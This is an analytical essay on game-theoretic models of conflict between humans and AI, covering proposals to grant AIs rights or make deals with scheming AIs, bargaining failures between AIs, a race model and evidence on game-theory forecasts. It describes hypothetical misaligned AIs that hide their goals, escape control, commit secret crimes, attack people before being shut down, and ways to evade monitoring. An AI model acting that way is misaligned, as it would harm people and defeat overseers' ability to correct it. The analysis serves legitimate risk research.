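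In the model, an attack is also worth 5,000 in total whenever it happens, as if the attacker lost everything it had earned from trade. An AI that kept its earnings would compare an attack only with the deals still to come. In a three-round example in the article's appendix, each round of trade brings 4 and a surprise attack brings 10. Trading throughout earns 12, but trading twice and then attacking would earn 18 if the AI kept its earnings. People could foresee this, so backward induction would rule out cooperation. Salib and Goldstein note elsewhere that cooperation requires an indefinite number of rounds, but this example has exactly three.

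Even if trade is worth more than an attack, both sides need some trust, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their solution turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. The table shows how confident each side must be that the other will keep the peace.

| Value of trade to each side | Number of deals, without discounting | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
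| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 3,000 | 20% |

So 1,667 deals are enough to make peace possible, but not likely. Salib and Goldstein argue that risk dominance favours cooperation, but with their payoffs this is true only if trade is worth more than 6,000. They suggest granting rights early, before AIs can threaten anyone, so that humans visibly cooperate first. People could force such weak systems to work only for them, so granting them rights would be more convincing than a promise.

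There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups have similar abilities and remain useful to each other, so the findings may not apply to an AI that is quickly overtaking its trading partners.

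### When human work is worth little

If people have nothing to sell but assets such as land and computers, trade can keep the peace only until an AI has bought what it wants. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still sell their labor, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying a slower accountant 300 dollars, because half an hour of her time is worth 500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more.

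This argument can hold however capable the AI becomes, but only if people don't also need the resource it is short of. If it is short of energy, every human worker uses up some of what it values most. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than conquest. As an AI becomes more capable, it can gain more from trade and still have less reason to keep the peace. Suppose the value of trade doubles from 60 to 120, the value of winning a conflict rises from 100 to 1,000, and losing is worth nothing. The AI now does better by fighting if its chance of winning is above 12 percent, down from 60 percent.

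Salib and Goldstein answer partly that war is destructive, so an AI would have to win quickly and with few losses, before people could destroy what it wanted. They suggest that even an unreliable off switch would help, as would a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, since people could manage without those chips more easily than an AI could. If such measures cut the value of winning from 1,000 to 200, the threshold would rise from 12 percent back to 60. However, a false alarm could trigger the emergency system, and an AI might attack it first.

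None of this restrains an AI that is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting. One reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein's introduction to a separate paper on the subject, compares AI doom to an asteroid or a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would make no difference against such a system, but they think only an extremely powerful AI would be in that position.

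### Power that keeps growing

An AI that is getting stronger has the same commitment problem as a rising state. If trade is worth 60 to the AI, victory 100 and defeat 0, it keeps the peace while its chance of winning is 20 percent but attacks once that chance passes 60 percent. People who expect this have a reason to shut the AI down early, which gives it a reason to attack before they do. Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model of war to humans and AI, and discusses commitment problems and information failures as possible causes of conflict.

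Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap because both sides gain from it. But profiting from trade now doesn't commit an AI to trading later, so much depends on the duties that Salib and Goldstein would attach to AI rights. They suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to record how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helps an AI escape control, because the violation may not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the rights to privacy, self-copying and self-improvement. These rules could slow the shift in power if people can detect violations and are still strong enough to punish them.

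Rights could speed up the shift in power, since an AI with money can buy chips and allies. Salib and Goldstein still think rights would reduce the danger on balance. They argue that conflict is practically certain without rights, so the worst rights can do is delay it until the AI is unbeatable.

This conclusion depends on how likely conflict is without rights. Suppose people would lose half of all early conflicts and every later one. If an early conflict is certain without rights, people have a 50 percent chance of losing, so rights help as long as they bring the chance of a later conflict below 50 percent. If an early conflict is only 30 percent likely, people have a 15 percent chance of losing, and rights help only if they bring the chance of a later conflict below that. The near-certainty of conflict comes from the original payoff table, so anyone who doubts the table should also doubt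 that granting rights is the safer choice.

### Integration through law

Matthew Barnett defends a similar policy in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects the first misaligned agents to be too weak to take over the world, and so to try to escape or ask for freedom instead. If people respond only with tighter control, these agents have a reason to hide their goals. Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly, while theft or fraud would risk deactivation, after which it would get none. Barnett would still keep some controls. He adds that the policy would do little harm if AIs turn out to share human goals, because they could give away what they earn.

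One commenter replies that an AI has a reason to cheat whatever the law allows. The AI can get more paperclips if it may own property, but perhaps more still if it also secretly starts a pandemic. Barnett cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents with different aims can usually find a deal that both prefer to war. The commenter answers that the deal here would be extortion, with the AI demanding money for not releasing the disease. Once people had paid, it or another AI could demand far more. If the AI plans to act in secret, it can't make the threat openly, so there may be no negotiation.

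In the commenter's example, the AI has a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Suppose it has assets worth 100, which would double if the crime succeeded and be lost entirely if it were caught. It would then have 120 on average if it committed the crime, compared with 100 if it didn't. To deter it, the authorities would have to catch more than half of such crimes, which would be difficult because an AI may need to commit one only once.

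Barnett concedes that some AIs, such as one that values stealing for its own sake, wouldn't cooperate under any legal system, but he thinks they are a small minority. The commenter doubts that human experience supports this. Most people rarely consider elaborate deceptions because they want to fit in with others, and AIs may not have this motive. Legal rights could still make honest work more attractive to an AI, but they wouldn't remove the need to monitor it.

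### Deals with particular AI systems

People could also offer a deal to a single AI system without changing its legal status, as *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) and *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) propose. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its makers' goals while pursuing its own.

The conflict threshold suggests that a small reward could be enough for such deals while AIs are weak. Suppose a scheming AI has a 5 percent chance of escaping and getting everything it wants, which it values at 100, and expects its makers to replace it otherwise. A reward worth more than 5 would be enough to make it reveal its goals, if it were sure its makers would deliver it. If it thinks its makers keep such promises only one time in four, the reward has to be worth more than 20. The reward needed also rises as the AI's chance of escape grows.

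The AI's goals matter as much as its strength. If it mainly wants one server to keep running undisturbed, a deal might give it 95 percent of what it would get by winning, and conflict would pay only if its chance of winning were above 95 percent. An AI that always wants more paperclips would be much harder to satisfy with a deal.

Salib and Goldstein point out that owners can currently break a promise to an AI without penalty. A company could make its offer more credible by handing the payment to an independent trustee. But paying AIs for admitting to dangerous goals also gives harmless AIs a reason to say they have such goals, so the company would need a way to check these claims.

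### When advanced AIs would fight each other

AIs that work for different owners could also fight each other, even if each does exactly what its owner wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several possible causes:

- Each side is unsure how strong or determined the other is.
- One side can't be trusted to keep an agreement.
- A false alarm leads one side to punish a defection that never happened.
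- Both sides have committed themselves to demands that can't both be met.
- One side doesn't look for a deal, or actually wants to harm the other.

Only the last of these requires an AI to have goals that its makers would reject. Such goals could arise in training, since the pressures that may have made some people spiteful, such as the benefits of punishing others or showing resolve, could also affect AIs that learn by competing.

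Greater intelligence may not prevent the other failures. An AI that bargains has a reason to hide how much it would concede, so even a very capable opponent may lack the data to work it out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds that agents that can make commitments need not end up in a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose two AIs have to divide 100, and each can commit itself to accepting no less than 60 before it learns what the other has done:

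| | Other stays flexible | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Commit to 60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

If both commit, they fight and get 30 each. Committing is the better choice for an AI that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to stay flexible. If each puts this chance at 70 percent, both commit and fight, although each would have been better off giving way. Each chose correctly given its beliefs about the other, but those beliefs were wrong.

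*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines conflicts that leave every AI involved worse off than some other outcome would have. It also considers conflicts that harm people but not the AIs. Two AIs that need only chips and electricity might lose little in a war that ruined farmland, so they would have a weak incentive to avoid it. Better bargaining between them wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else.

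One proposed remedy is to give an AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what it really cares about. For instance, the AI might treat someone pressing a certain button as being just as bad as someone destroying its owner's factory. An opponent that wants concessions can then threaten to press the button instead, and if it carries out the threat, the factory survives. This works only if the AI responds to both threats in the same way, the opponent can see that it does, and the opponent has no reason to prefer threatening the factory.

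The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that very capable AIs will often find ways to cooperate, and that people with trustworthy AI assistants would be better at solving cooperation problems than people now. It still sees reasons to start working on these problems early. Developers may lose control of AI before they have such assistants, or competition may leave them no time to use them. Even AIs that do what their owners want will have to bargain over how to design their successors, and a bad bargaining method adopted then could be hard to change later.

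## How much weight a risk assessment can put on such models

Models of AI races and AI conflict give conditions under which defection pays. A risk assessor has to judge how likely those conditions are to hold and whether the model fits the situation at all. One way to do this is as follows:

1. State the risk as an inequality.
2. Put a range on each parameter and write down the reason for it.
3. Calculate how much of the combined range satisfies the inequality.
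4. Change the structure of the model as well as its numbers, and calculate again.
5. Name an observation that would change the answer.

### The race condition as an example

In the RAND model, the race to AGI is a Prisoner's Dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, where x is a cautious country's chance of winning, A − B is the advantage of coming first, and c is each country's loss from accelerating. The left side is the expected gain from accelerating.

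Suppose an assessor thinks that 0.5 − x lies between 0 and 0.3, A − B between 0 and 100, and c between 0 and 30, with every value in each range equally likely and the three numbers independent. The gain from accelerating, (0.5 − x)(A − B), then averages 0.15 × 50 = 7.5. Because the gain never exceeds 30, the chance that c is smaller than a given gain is that gain divided by 30. The condition therefore holds with a probability of 7.5/30, or 25 percent.

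| Change to the assumptions | Probability that the condition holds |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| A − B goes up to 200 | 45% |
| c goes up to 60 | 12.5% |
| Both go up | 25% |
| A − B runs from −50 to 50 | 6% |
| c is always 0.3 times A − B | 0% |
| Countries can respond each round, and AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each | 5% |

Doubling one range nearly doubles or halves the result. How the assessor spreads probability within a range also matters. If the assessor spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude for c, so that c is as likely to be between 0.3 and 3 as between 3 and 30, the result rises to 58 percent. The original 25 percent reflects the ranges the assessor chose, and nobody has measured any of these quantities.

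The last three rows change how the model works. Abraham and colleagues suggest the first two as extensions. A − B can be negative if the second country benefits from the first one's work. The prize and the danger may be linked, for example if more capable AGI is both more valuable and harder to control. The last row uses the repeated version of the race, in which both countries play grim trigger and earn the same in the meantime whatever they do.

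The answer also depends on which risk is being assessed. The 25 percent is the probability that a country would accelerate even if it were sure its rival would be cautious. The probability that it would accelerate rises to 45 percent if it thinks its rival is only 50 percent likely to be cautious. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium throughout the range, because a country always does better to accelerate if its rival does. Reporting 25 percent as the chance of a race could therefore greatly understate the risk.

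Knowing c, the cost of a catastrophe, would help a great deal, since the probability is 53 percent if c is 5 and 6 percent if c is 20. But it is hard to measure the cost of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. It should be easier to study x, the chance that a cautious developer beats a hasty one, because developers differ in how long they delay a model for safety tests. If cautious developers won almost as often as hasty ones, with x at 0.45, the probability would fall to 8 percent, while at an x of 0.2 it would be 50 percent. The assessor should decide in advance which developers and delays to count, since it is easy to explain away an unwelcome result afterwards.

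### How well game theorists forecast real conflicts

Such calculations are more useful if game theory is good at predicting what people do. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested this on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a disagreement over revenue between American football players and team owners. Participants read a description and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some, mostly students, relied on their own judgement. Others acted out the conflict in groups, and the group's decision counted as its forecast. Green also collected forecasts from 21 game theorists.

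*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one of the six conflicts and added three, including a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over water from the Euphrates. The table shows the average share of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Method | Six conflicts | Eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
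| Choosing at random | 27% | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% (207) | 31% (354) |
| Game theorists | 37% (99) | 31% (101) |
| Role-playing | 64% (158) | 62% (105) |

The game theorists' lead in the first study came almost entirely from the conflict that Green later dropped. The board of a drug company had to decide what to do about one of its drugs, and the consumers on the other side took no part. Game theorists were right about that conflict 84 percent of the time and unaided judges 34 percent. The other five conflicts were more like games because the parties responded to each other, and in those game theorists were right 28 percent of the time and unaided judges 27 percent.

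Many people would have expected the opposite. Among 77 people with an interest in conflicts, asked before they heard the results, the median estimate was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-players.

The experiments may understate the value of game theory, though. Green wrote to 558 game theorists for the first study, and most of those who explained their refusal said they were too busy. Those who took part spent an average of less than 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students read the game theorists' explanations and rated their use of game theory at an average of 2.2 out of 10, so the study may have tested the experts' hunches more than game theory. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

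Green replies that forecasters who spent more time or had more experience did no better, and that experts who left their theory aside presumably thought it wasn't worth applying. Erev, Roth and colleagues objected that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better, so Green chose the three new conflicts to address this. The game theorists were right 39 percent of the time on these, the unaided judges 33 percent and the role-players 63 percent.

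Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the game theorists' accuracy ranged from 0 percent for a company takeover to 75 percent for the water dispute. Role-playing was the most accurate method in all eight. It may be less accurate for predicting what advanced AI would do, because a student can imagine being a nurse or a manager more easily than being an AI with unfamiliar goals.

### A forecasting model with a disputed record

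The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita reports much better results from a computer model. Experts estimate each party's position, influence and concern about the issue, and the model calculates which parties would challenge each other and which would give way. An article from the Hoover Institution quotes Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who said the agency tested the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it 90 percent accurate.

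Bueno de Mesquita (2011) concedes in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* that it is unclear what this figure means, because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Green had pointed out that the experts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that, according to Feder, the model was exactly right in about 60 percent of cases and the experts half as often.

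Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, had objected that a 90 percent hit rate is no achievement if the questions are easy, such as whether it will stay dry in Phoenix, and that experts are easy to beat. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) replies that his model handled difficult questions, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran.

He also used a newer model, with only data from 1980, to predict the level of democracy in about 100 countries from 1981 to 2008. A forecast of no change did better in the 1980s, and his model did better after about 1990. But he developed the model long after 1980, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have made the forecast in 1980.

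Decisions by the European Union allow a fairer comparison, because researchers have tested several models on the same cases. One researcher, Achen, averaged the members' positions, weighted by their influence and how much they cared. This simple average did at least as well as any of the more complex models, including Bueno de Mesquita's original one.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks the European Union is too cooperative to suit his models. On nine issues with complete data, his newer model had a mean error of 8.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.8 for the weighted average. When he replaced one of the model's inputs with a constant, the error rose to about 22. Nine issues are too few to settle which method is more accurate.

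Outsiders have also found it hard to check the method. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, found no clear description of the model in the open literature and had to reconstruct it from his publications.

If a weighted average can do about as well as the original model, much of the model's success probably came from the experts' knowledge of what the parties wanted. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much harm uncontrolled AGI would do.

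### Weaknesses that remain with good numbers

Game theory often permits many outcomes, as the folk theorem shows for patient players who meet repeatedly. The choice of model can matter even in a single round. The 2007 blog post *Is Game Theory in Trouble?* quotes an argument that economists can choose the players' possible strategies so that nearly any feasible outcome becomes an equilibrium.

In the earlier cartel example, competition pushed the price down to the production cost of 2 euros. This result assumes that firms choose prices. With the same costs and customers, two firms that choose quantities instead would each sell about 2,667 units at 4.67 euros. An analyst who picks the model after seeing the price therefore hasn't predicted that price.

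Analysts can make a similar mistake with payoffs by inferring them from the behaviour they want to explain. If a lab races, they conclude that it values winning more than safety, and if it pauses, they conclude the reverse. The behaviour can't test either conclusion because each was inferred from it, and the first overlooks labs that would prefer mutual caution but race because they distrust their rivals. A better approach is to estimate the payoffs from one kind of decision, such as how much a lab spends on safety, and test whether they predict another, such as whether it will admit inspectors.

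Misperception can cause a race even when the race condition is false, as in Plous's perceptual dilemma. The RAND model rules this out by assuming that both countries see the same benefits and risks. But suppose accelerating raises a country's expected prize by 16, both countries put the cost at 30, and each believes the other puts it at 10. Each then expects the other to accelerate, and accelerates too.

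People also perceive simple games differently from how game theorists do. In *Optimal prediction of decisions and model selection in social dilemmas using block models*, Cobo-López and colleagues (2020) correctly predicted 74 percent of people's decisions in two-player games. The groups of games that best explained those decisions differed from those game theory suggests.

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) compares how well models that allow for human limitations predict data they were not fitted to. A simple two-parameter model did better than any existing model. People can therefore be fairly predictable when researchers know the payoffs and have data from similar games, but there have been no earlier AGI races to supply such data.

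Treating a country as one player causes a different problem, because a group may have no consistent ranking of the outcomes. Suppose three ministers vote on AI policy:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Treaty | Race | Pause alone |
| Industry | Race | Pause alone | Treaty |
| Science | Pause alone | Treaty | Race |

Two of the three ministers prefer a treaty to racing, two prefer racing to pausing alone, and two prefer pausing alone to a treaty. These majority preferences form a cycle, so nobody can assign the government payoffs that match them. The policy may depend on the order in which the ministers vote on the options.

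### Showing that a risk is possible or likely

A model can show that a risk is possible by giving one consistent set of assumptions under which it occurs. The Stag Hunt, for example, shows that rational countries could race even if they all prefer mutual caution. Showing that a risk is likely also requires evidence that the assumptions usually hold.

The models of AI races and AI conflict support claims that a risk is possible, but by themselves they can't show that it is likely, because the evidence for their inputs is thin. Tests on current language models don't supply the missing evidence because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation points out, toy games are weak evidence about advanced agents. Green quotes the economist Robert Wilson, who thinks game theory identifies "the things to take into account" rather than giving specific answers. This still helps an assessor, who might otherwise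 ignore x or forget to ask what each country believes about the other.

Even an assessor who accepts the 25 percent has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If they think the RAND model is 50 percent likely to be right, it contributes 12.5 percentage points to the probability that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the model is wrong, the probability of a Prisoner's Dilemma could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the overall probability is between 12.5 and 62.5 percent.

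Whether such a wide range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a race of this kind would do damage worth 100, and a precaution would halve the chance of it. A precaution that costs 1 is worthwhile if the race is more than 2 percent likely, which is true throughout the range. A precaution that costs 20 is worthwhile only above 40 percent, so justifying it requires evidence from outside the model.
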